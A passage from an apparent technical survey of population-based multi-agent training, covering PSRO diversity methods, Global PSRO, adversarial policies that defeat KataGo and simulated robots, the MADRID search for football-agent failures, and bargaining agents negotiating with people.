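Neither bonus reduced exploitability below that of Pipeline PSRO, and the behavioural bonus alone tripled it. Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is the wrong test for a population because it depends on which mixture the solver picks. In their example, one player has rock, paper and scissors, and the other has only rock. In the equilibrium of that restricted game, the first player always plays paper, which is fully exploitable, even though that player has every policy needed for perfect play. They therefore measured how well the population could do with its best possible mixture against an opponent free to use any policy. Against the strongest opponents they trained, the two bonuses together scored −0.122, slightly better than Pipeline PSRO's −0.125.

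In a football simulator with eleven players per side, the policies trained with both bonuses won an average of 60 per cent of their games against policies from the other methods, and had the largest goal difference against the game's built-in teams. Liu and colleagues didn't compute exploitability for football, because a learned best response could be far from the true one. They also tuned the bonus weights extensively for each experiment.

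### Why more payoff profiles need not help

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, developed the idea of judging a population by its best mixture. Their measure, population exploitability, is the exploitability of the population's least exploitable mixture, which is the quantity that anytime double oracle minimises. Adding a policy never raises it, so a poor addition wastes a round of training but doesn't make the population worse.

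They prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. Their counterexample gives one player stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors, which beat the ordinary version of the same action instead of tying with it. This player already has ordinary scissors, strong rock and strong paper, while the opponent's population contains only rock, paper and a mixture of the two. The first player can now add one of two policies:

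- Strong scissors loses to rock and beats paper, exactly as ordinary scissors does. It adds no new payoff profile, because the opponent's population has no scissors to reveal the difference.
- An equal mixture of ordinary and strong rock earns 1/2 against rock and −1 against paper. No mixture of the existing policies has this profile, so it enlarges the gamescape.

A rule that rewards new profiles would choose the second policy, which is useless because strong rock alone always does at least as well. Adding it leaves the average that the player can guarantee at 1/5 per game against an opponent who can choose rock, paper or scissors. Adding strong scissors instead would raise the guarantee to 1/3, because an equal mixture of the three strong actions earns 1/3 against any choice.

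### Policy space diversity

Yao and colleagues' remedy is to measure the distance between policies themselves, without using their results against particular opponents. A new policy maximizes

payoff against the opponents' mixture + λ × distance to the nearest mixture of stored policies

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the policies' action probabilities in the situations that arise during play. In practice, the researchers sample some mixtures of the stored policies and use the closest one. Computing the bonus took 8 per cent of the running time in Leduc poker.

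Strong scissors earns this bonus in the counterexample because no mixture of the player's existing policies plays it. The researchers prove that each optimal new policy enlarges the set of mixtures available to the player, and that the process can stop only at an equilibrium. But PSRO with exact best responses has both properties without a bonus. Useless policies can also enlarge the set, as twig does, which is as far from any mixture of rock, paper and scissors as a policy can be. The bonus is therefore justified only if it speeds up the search in practice.

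In Leduc poker, it did at moderate weights:

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

The best weight for the bonus cut exploitability by 40 per cent, but the largest weight left it higher than with no bonus. Exploitability fell much further in the game with peaks on a plane, from 0.409 without the bonus to 0.017 at λ = 2. The researchers offer no rule for choosing λ in a new game, where measuring exploitability for several values may be impossible.

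In eight-card Goofspiel, which was too large for the researchers to track exploitability exactly, the method won 58 per cent of its games against ordinary PSRO, 63 per cent against Pipeline PSRO and 64 per cent against rectified Nash. On the table of 888 StarCraft policies, it was the least exploitable method in the comparison. Perez Nieves and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had each reported the same result for their own method on that table.

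### Global PSRO

A diversity bonus is an indirect way to choose a policy that lowers population exploitability. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the population's exploitability after adding each of several candidate policies, and keep the candidate with the lowest estimate.

They first prove a limit on solvers that use only the restricted game's payoffs, such as Nash, uniform, AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics. For any such solver, any starting policy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every policy.

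The proof builds the game while the algorithm runs. Whenever the solver produces a new mixture that the existing policies exploit too little, the construction adds a policy that beats all the earlier ones and is the best response to that mixture. The added policy was not the best response to any previous mixture, so the algorithm need not have found it sooner. The last policy beats all the others, so always playing it is the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm's number-naming game makes double oracle go through a similar sequence, but the new theorem applies to every solver of this type.

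In some of these games, a solver designed for the game can finish within S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of policies the equilibrium uses, while the original solver still has to go through all the policies. Designing such a solver requires knowing the full game in advance, so the result shows only that information from outside the restricted game can help a great deal. The theorem also assumes exact best responses, so it does not directly cover methods that add a diversity bonus to the response.

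Global PSRO gathers some of the missing information by testing candidate policies. In each round, it takes one mixture from an ordinary solver and draws several others at random, then trains a candidate response to each. As in *NeuPL*, a single network represents all the responses. The algorithm tentatively adds each candidate to the population, adjusts the mixture to make it as hard to exploit as possible, and trains an opponent against that mixture. The opponent's winnings estimate the population's exploitability. The algorithm keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained against it. An estimate can be too low because the opponent was poorly trained, so the score penalizes candidates that the best mixture hardly uses.

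The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards. Zhang and colleagues gave each method 153.6 million steps of play, including the steps Global PSRO used to compare candidates. The table gives the estimated population exploitability of the methods that can use different solvers.

| Solver | PSRO | PSRO with policy space diversity | NeuPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.142 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
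| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Uniform | 0.230 | 0.149 | 0.170 |

Global PSRO reached 0.046, less than a third of the best result with policy space diversity. The diversity bonus clearly helped with the uniform solver and projected replicator dynamics, but made little difference with the other two. After the first 19.2 million steps, the bonus had raised exploitability with all four solvers, so any benefit appeared only later.

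These estimates contain noticeable error. Global PSRO's figure rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although true population exploitability cannot rise as policies are added. The gap between 0.046 and 0.149 is several times larger than that rise. But the estimates depend on trained opponents, which may have missed weaknesses in any of the populations.

Global PSRO also had lower population exploitability than policy space diversity in Leduc poker, where the researchers could calculate it exactly. Much of the advantage disappeared when they chose among the same candidates at random or considered only the ordinary solver's candidate. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with a Nash solver did slightly better than Global PSRO, presumably because the full game is so small that the restricted game soon resembles it.

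Diversity remained useful for producing candidates. When Zhang and colleagues gave candidates diversity bonuses of varying strength but still selected them by estimated exploitability, results improved most in Leduc poker and less consistently elsewhere. A candidate that was different but useless could earn the bonus and still not be selected. The method has been tried only in two-player zero-sum games, and Zhang and colleagues note that population exploitability is harder to compute in games with more players or mixed interests.

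### A team of chess players

Diversity can also help in a game where cycles matter less. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a team of chess players based on AlphaZero could solve positions that a single strong program fails to solve. Many of these puzzles are easier for people than for computers because the solution involves a counterintuitive move, a very long plan, or a position unlike any in the program's training games.

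One network represents the whole team, with an extra input that identifies the player. Each player except the first earns a bonus for putting its pieces, on average, on different squares from its most similar teammate. A bonus that grew without limit would produce players that are different but bad at chess, so the researchers multiply the bonus by 1 − (d/ℓ)³, where d is the distance to the nearest teammate and ℓ is a target distance. This factor is 7/8 at half the target distance and 0 at the target, where the player can concentrate on winning. Beyond the target, the factor is negative and pulls the player back towards its teammate.

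The resulting players preferred different openings, built different pawn structures and castled on different sides. Across five sets of difficult puzzles, the team solved significantly more than AlphaZero. The most generous scoring method counts a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer, which gives the team several attempts and requires knowing the right answer. The researchers also tested methods that choose one player's move without that knowledge, which also outperformed AlphaZero.

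Some of the improvement came simply from having several players. Teams of ordinary AlphaZero players that differed only in their random seeds also solved more puzzles than one player. But more diverse teams solved more puzzles than less diverse ones, and the first player alone, which received no diversity bonus, solved more puzzles than AlphaZero.

In full games, the best member of the team was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, enough to score about 54 per cent against it. Different players were better in different openings, and choosing a player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points, or about 57 per cent. Neither result measures how the team would fare against an opponent trained to exploit it.

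Zahavy and colleagues also tried choosing training opponents to make the players' results more diverse. This brought no substantial gain over self-play or PSRO's usual choice of opponents. They suggest that chess is close to transitive, so methods designed to deal with cycles would have little to improve.

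## Searching for flaws in trained Go and football agents

In AlphaStar's league, the exploiters' targets were still training and could adapt. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training. Later researchers used the same approach against the strongest publicly available Go program.

### Simulated robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

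The victims were simulated humanoid robots that another team had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The attacker controlled only the opponent's body. It could observe the victim's actions but not the victim's neural network, and it could change what the victim saw only by moving. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of its victim's total.

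In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from the original self-play training won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversary won 86 per cent. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of the time, but it beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1 per cent of their games, so a strange posture alone does not explain the adversary's success.

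The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. In sumo, a robot that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of matches, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary performed poorly against four-legged robots, where it had fewer joint positions to manipulate.

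Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner then forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Mixing both opponents during retraining reduced the forgetting. New adversaries trained against either version of the runner won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found the change of method somewhat encouraging, because confusing the runner no longer seemed to be enough. They proposed continually adding new agents to a pool and training against each for a long time.

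They studied only zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable when players need each other's help. The same difficulty arises in the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi. The robots also performed below human level, so their flaws might have come from a general lack of skill.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

That excuse does not apply to tests in Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much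 KataGo searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights. They changed ordinary self-play training in three ways:

- The adversary learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.
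- When the adversary's tree search reaches the victim's turn, it draws a move from KataGo's network. A normal search would assume that the opponent plays like the searcher.
- Training starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to the latest version with more and more search.

The third change makes early wins possible, which Timbers and colleagues' exploiter never got against the stronger versions of their chess agent.

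The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules, a few stray stones denied KataGo most of its territory. The trick would not win a game between people, and the flaw resembles one that Timbers and colleagues had found in their own Go agent. Wang and colleagues therefore forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost its next 1,000 games, and the researchers trained a second one.

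### The cyclic attack

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. Often this estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

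KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans at 4,096 visits, but this adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. More search lowered the adversary's win rate slowly, to 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes KataGo more than an hour on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the amount used to train KataGo.

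The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every amateur. The three therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* had placed most such cycles among weak policies. The adversary and the amateurs are weak, but KataGo is superhuman, and training by self-play had not protected it from the adversary.

The trained adversary did badly against other programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search kept predicting KataGo's moves. People had more success with its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones,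 a head start with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The programs evidently share the weakness, although a particular adversary may depend on details of the program it trained against.

### Defending against a known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as players sent in new examples. Even this small share quickly changed how the network evaluated many such positions. A commenter on the 2023 blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* infers that rings must have been much rarer than that in ordinary self-play, too rare for the network to learn a general way to evaluate them.

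The defence worked against the adversary it was based on. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. They then trained the adversary against the defended networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. After that, it won 47 per cent of games against a defended network using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

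In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences, by training new adversaries against each one.

| Defended network | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
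| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

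### Seeded positions

The December 2023 network had trained on ring positions more than twice as much as the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues looked for a different kind of flaw by starting one adversary from an early checkpoint of Wang and colleagues' adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings. The new adversary found the gift attack using 6 per cent of the victim's training compute.

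The gift attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But that capture would recreate an earlier position, so the rule forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Extra search helps KataGo more against this attack than against the ring attacks.

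Ring attacks also still worked. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, gives win rates of 65 and 27 per cent for a cyclic adversary they had trained further. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network.

At 65,536 visits, the newer network lost about twice as often as the older one, although it was stronger and had been exposed to more attacks. The two networks faced different adversaries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which was more robust. The older network's 27 per cent loss rate may well have reflected a weaker attack.

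### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding relied on people to collect positions. The second defence, iterated adversarial training, has an adversary supply them:

1. Start with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary.
2. Train the victim further, with 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the newest adversary and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate levels off.
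3. Train the adversary further against a frozen copy of the new victim. Stop when it wins most of its games at a chosen level of search, or when it has used up its compute budget.
4. Go back to step 2, for nine rounds in all.

Every victim learned to beat the adversary it trained against, usually winning more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. However, the ninth adversary, which used 26 per cent as much training compute as the final victim, won 42 per cent of its games against that victim at 65,536 visits. Forgetting does not explain these losses, because each victim also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data.

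The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against their victims, but the ninth adversary beat all of those victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. On their own, the earlier results might have misleadingly suggested that the victims were robust.

They also trained a separate adversary, not used in the nine rounds, starting again from the early checkpoint. It too learned to attack rings. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how it induces the victim first to place stones in parallel pairs, a shape that is often efficient in normal games, and then to join them into a ring. This adversary won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the victim. At 256 visits, its win rate passed 60 per cent after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had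 learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

The nine rounds helped more when the victim searched further. The same adversary won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. Another adversary, started from the finished cyclic one, also failed against victims that searched heavily. The original cyclic adversary had adapted quickly to victims that searched more, so the defence made attacks harder, at least against victims with time to search.

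### A different network architecture

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs use. Such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so it might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part.

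The researchers trained this Go program only on its own games, so it could not have learned the flaw from games played by convolutional programs. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits to a cyclic adversary trained against it. It also lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it and cannot beat an amateur by ordinary play.

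The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since an agent that plays only against copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side ever challenges. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

### Would a population have done better?

Iterated training, like PSRO, alternates between new attacks and new defences. But the victim trained in each round against the newest adversary, while PSRO trains against a mixture of stored policies. The failure of iterated training after nine rounds is therefore only indirect evidence about PSRO. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible way to make a Go program robust, but they did not try it.

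The choice of mixture may matter less than the choice of adversaries. In the nine rounds, each new victim beat the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary generally beat the earlier victims. A Nash solver would therefore put nearly all its weight on the newest adversary, and PSRO would have trained the victim against much the same opponent. A solver that kept some weight on older adversaries would have added opponents that the victim already beat.

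A more varied set of adversaries might have helped. Every adversary in the nine rounds continued from the one before and kept attacking rings, varying the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. A human defender handles all these versions in much the same way, but a victim that had learned to stop one often failed against the next.

Tseng and colleagues conclude from this that defences generalise poorly from the attacks used in training to similar ones, and that the training contains too little variety to make up for it. Adding variety takes a lot of compute, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. The researchers hope that attack methods needing less compute would let a victim train against a much larger collection of attacks. That would help only if the collection eventually covered the ways of building a ring, or if the victim began to generalise.

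### KataGo in 2026

In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they are significantly stronger at nearly the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These gains are in ordinary strength, and there seems to be no published attempt to train an adversary against the new networks. An earlier study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), tested a network combining convolutional and transformer architectures against ring attacks. The network played 720 games from 24 openings, but the opponent was the original cyclic adversary, which the seeded KataGo networks had learned to beat. According to Tseng and colleagues, the combined network was more robust than a convolutional one of similar size but still vulnerable.

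In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer still counts circular groups among the positions that Go programs struggle with.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but his victory had a different explanation. He had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

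Shin therefore won by protecting an advantage through ordinary strong play. The researcher who used the ring attack had given KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won, though against a bot from before the defences. The gap between these handicaps gives some idea of how far a program's worst result can fall below its normal strength.

### Searching for starting positions in football

All these attacks search for an opponent, and training gives an adversary little incentive to find a second trick once it has a reliable one. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that keeps the opponent fixed, searches for starting positions instead, and stores many different failures at once.

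MADRID was applied to TiZero, an agent for a football simulator with eleven players per side. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, mostly by self-play through a series of hand-designed exercises, and had clearly beaten earlier agents. Each starting position consists of the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

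A position where TiZero concedes may simply be hopeless, so MADRID looks for regret. True regret requires the best possible policy, which nobody has. MADRID therefore uses 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three bots built into the simulator. For a starting position θ, a reference policy R and TiZero T, it computes

estimated regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

where V(A, B) is A's average result against B from position θ, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. In both terms the opponent is TiZero, and only the team on the other side changes. If R does better there, TiZero could have done better too. Like an exploiter's winnings, the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

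Suppose R scores in three of four attempts and the fourth ends without a goal. V(R, T) is then 0.75. If TiZero concedes in all four attempts from the same position, V(T, T) is −1 and the estimated regret is 1.75. MADRID found one position with this estimated regret, which is close to the maximum of 2.

To keep the failures varied, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores one starting position for each cell and reference policy, 8,160 in all. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and ball by small random amounts, and estimates the regret again. The new position replaces the one stored in its cell only if its regret is higher, so a position near the halfway line can be kept even if one in front of the goal has higher regret.

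On random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average. On the positions that MADRID kept, a weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90 per cent of cases and scored against it in about 70 per cent. Making small changes to known failures was an efficient way to find worse ones, since a simpler search that generated every candidate from scratch found less regret, even though it also kept the best position for each cell.

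The stored positions revealed several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero passed to team-mates who were plainly offside, where the reference policies kept the ball and scored.
- From some positions it shot into its own goal without any pressure from the opponent.
- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving attacker could walk past three of them.
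- It shot from narrow angles when a few more steps would have given it a better chance.
- It kept the ball when a team-mate was in a better position to score, although even the simulator's easy bot passed in such cases.

These failures are more varied than the ring attacks on KataGo, and they are easy to interpret because each comes with a policy that did better. It is less clear how much they matter in a match, because the search can place players anywhere, including in arrangements that may never arise in normal play. Luck also probably inflates some of the estimates, since each rests on only four repetitions and MADRID keeps the highest ones. The search would miss any flaw shared by all 51 reference policies, which is a real risk because 48 of them are earlier versions of TiZero.

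Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a related method, MAESTRO, that does train on what it finds. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a separate store of environments in which the learner has high regret. Samvelyan tested the method in laser tag and car racing.

The separate stores matter because choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest environment independently may not give the hardest combination. Suppose the learner's regret against opponent A is 0.5 on each of two maps, while against opponent B it is 0.9 on the first map and 0 on the second. On average, A is the harder opponent and the first map is the harder map, but pairing them gives a regret of only 0.5. Training on that pair would miss the learner's largest weakness, which is against B on the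 first map.

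## Bargaining and other games with several players or partly shared interests

Go and simulated football are games between two sides with opposed interests. In principle, each game has an equilibrium policy whose average result no opponent can push below a fixed value. That guarantee no longer holds when a game has more than two players or the players share some interests.

### Two drivers on one road

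Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each keeps either left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, each earns 1. Otherwise they crash and each loses 10. As in the coordination game with options A and B, both matching outcomes are equilibria.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can take their policies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. This is not generally true in games with more players or partly shared interests. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, point out that equilibrium payoffs are guaranteed only if everyone plays the same equilibrium, which no player can ensure alone. For example, a driver who always keeps left has zero regret among others who keep left, but crashes in a country where people keep right. Low regret therefore means that a particular combination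 of policies is stable, but the individual policies may not be robust.

A game with three players has the same problem even if it is zero-sum. For example, the road game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the drivers' total, but the drivers still crash.

Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game efficiently, but no efficient method is known for general games. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, note that even approximate equilibria are intractable to compute in some classes of two-player games.

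Double oracle's stopping argument still holds if the algorithm can solve each restricted game exactly, but the equilibrium it reaches may be a poor one. If both drivers start with only "left", the best response to left is left, so the search stops without trying right, even if keeping right would give both drivers twice the payoff. Bighashdel and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting, in which the search finds one equilibrium and leaves the rest of the game unexplored.

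### Deal or No Deal

Both sides in a bargaining game want a deal, but each wants a larger share of it. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) trained PSRO agents to bargain and then had them negotiate with people for money.

Their game, Deal or No Deal, has a pool of five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 to each. The players take turns to propose a split, for up to ten turns in total, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. For example, take a pool of one book, two hats and three balls:

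| | Book | Each hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to player 1** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Value to player 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Player 2 should get the balls, which are worthless to player 1. If player 1 takes everything else, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 3. If player 2 also gets the book, they earn 6 each.

### Tree search as the oracle

Li and colleagues trained each response with an adapted version of AlphaZero, which combines learning and search. AlphaZero looks ahead from a known position, but a negotiator doesn't know the other player's values. Each of the 300 simulations in a search therefore starts by guessing those values and the policy the other player is using. A neural network trained on earlier games predicts the values from the offers so far. The search then draws one of the stored policies at random, with probabilities calculated by Bayes' rule. If two policies were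 equally likely at first, and one makes the observed offer 60 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the first now has a probability of 75 per cent.

Each simulation plays forward from these guesses until it reaches a new situation, where a second network estimates the final payoff. The agent makes the move that the simulations chose most often. A learner without search still scored lower than the searching agents against an opponent trained by self-play, even after 20,000 games. The first network's guesses also became about as useful as exact probabilities, which take too much computation to calculate in large games.

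### The Nash bargaining solver

The researchers also proposed a meta-strategy solver based on the Nash bargaining solution, John Nash's 1950 rule for choosing among possible agreements. For two players it maximizes

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

where x is a probability distribution over combinations of stored policies, uᵢ(x) is player i's average payoff and dᵢ is what player i gets without a deal. In the example, dᵢ is 0. The split that gives 10 and 3 has the larger sum, 13, but its product is only 30. The even split has a product of 36. A lottery that picks the even split three times in four, and the other split otherwise, does slightly better, with average payoffs of 7 and 5.25 and a product of 36.75.

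The solver maximizes the logarithm of the product in small uphill steps. When x can be any joint distribution, every local maximum of this logarithm is also a global maximum. Li and colleagues prove that the method converges if every possible outcome is better than no deal for every player by at least some fixed margin. The result need not be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs and mutual betrayal as the no-deal outcome, the rule selects mutual cooperation, where each player would gain by betraying the other.

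The researchers tested the solver in Colored Trails, a three-player game in which two players offer to trade coloured chips with a third and all three use chips to move towards a flag. They measured how far the outcomes were from those where no player can gain without another losing. Nash bargaining solvers took five of the top six places. The best of them beat the next solver by 3 points, and each leftover chip is worth 10 points.

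### Negotiating with people

For the human study, Li and colleagues played 113 agents against each other and picked five: the two most competitive PSRO agents, the most cooperative one, the fairest one and an agent trained by plain self-play. None of the five used the Nash bargaining solver, but the cooperative and fair agents used the product of the two players' payoffs as their search goal. Three of the PSRO agents used correlated equilibria, defined below, to choose their training opponents.

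In all, 129 people played 547 games against the agents and earned 10 cents per point. A separate group of 217 people played 483 games among themselves and averaged 6.93 points.

| Agent | Solver | Goal of the search | Person's points | Agent's points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | no search | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | Correlated | Own payoff, less a penalty for inequality | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
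| Competitive 2 | Coarse correlated | Own payoff | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | Uniform | Product of payoffs | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | Correlated | Product of payoffs | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

The self-play agent earned the most for itself in games with people, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The two competitive PSRO agents earned the least, despite ranking near the top of the tournament between agents.

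The fair agent and its human partners averaged nearly as much as pairs of people did, and the difference is within the margin of error. But the human partner got most of the benefit. Someone who sent this agent to negotiate would have earned about a point less than people typically earned for themselves.

The agents' behaviour with people seems to have depended more on their search goals, or on how they used their stored policies in play, than on the solver PSRO used to mix their training opponents. The cooperative and fair agents in the table differed only in their solver, and their average scores are too close to separate. The fair agent and the first competitive agent had the same solver but differed in the other two respects, and their averages differ by 1.39 points, well beyond the margin of error.

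These results leave out games that ran past the two-minute limit, which made up 15 per cent of games with agents and 6 per cent of games between people. Counting them as failed deals would widen the gap between agents and people. The agents' deliberate pauses of about ten seconds per move may have caused some of the timeouts.

### Correlated equilibria and traffic lights

Marris and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with the correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device draws a combination of actions and privately sends each player its own action. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing and each can go or wait. A driver who goes while the other waits earns 1, a driver who waits earns 0, and if both go, they crash and each earns −10. In the Nash equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each goes with probability 1/11. Both wait 83 per cent of the time, they occasionally crash, and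 each earns 0 on average.

A traffic light does better by telling one driver to go and the other to wait, with each driver equally likely to be told to go. Each driver can tell from their own instruction what the other will do, so neither gains by disobeying. Each earns 1/2 on average.

More formally, let σ(a, b) be the probability that the device recommends a to one player and b to the others. The distribution σ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

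Σ over b of σ(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0

A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player would gain by deciding to ignore the device's recommendation before hearing it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

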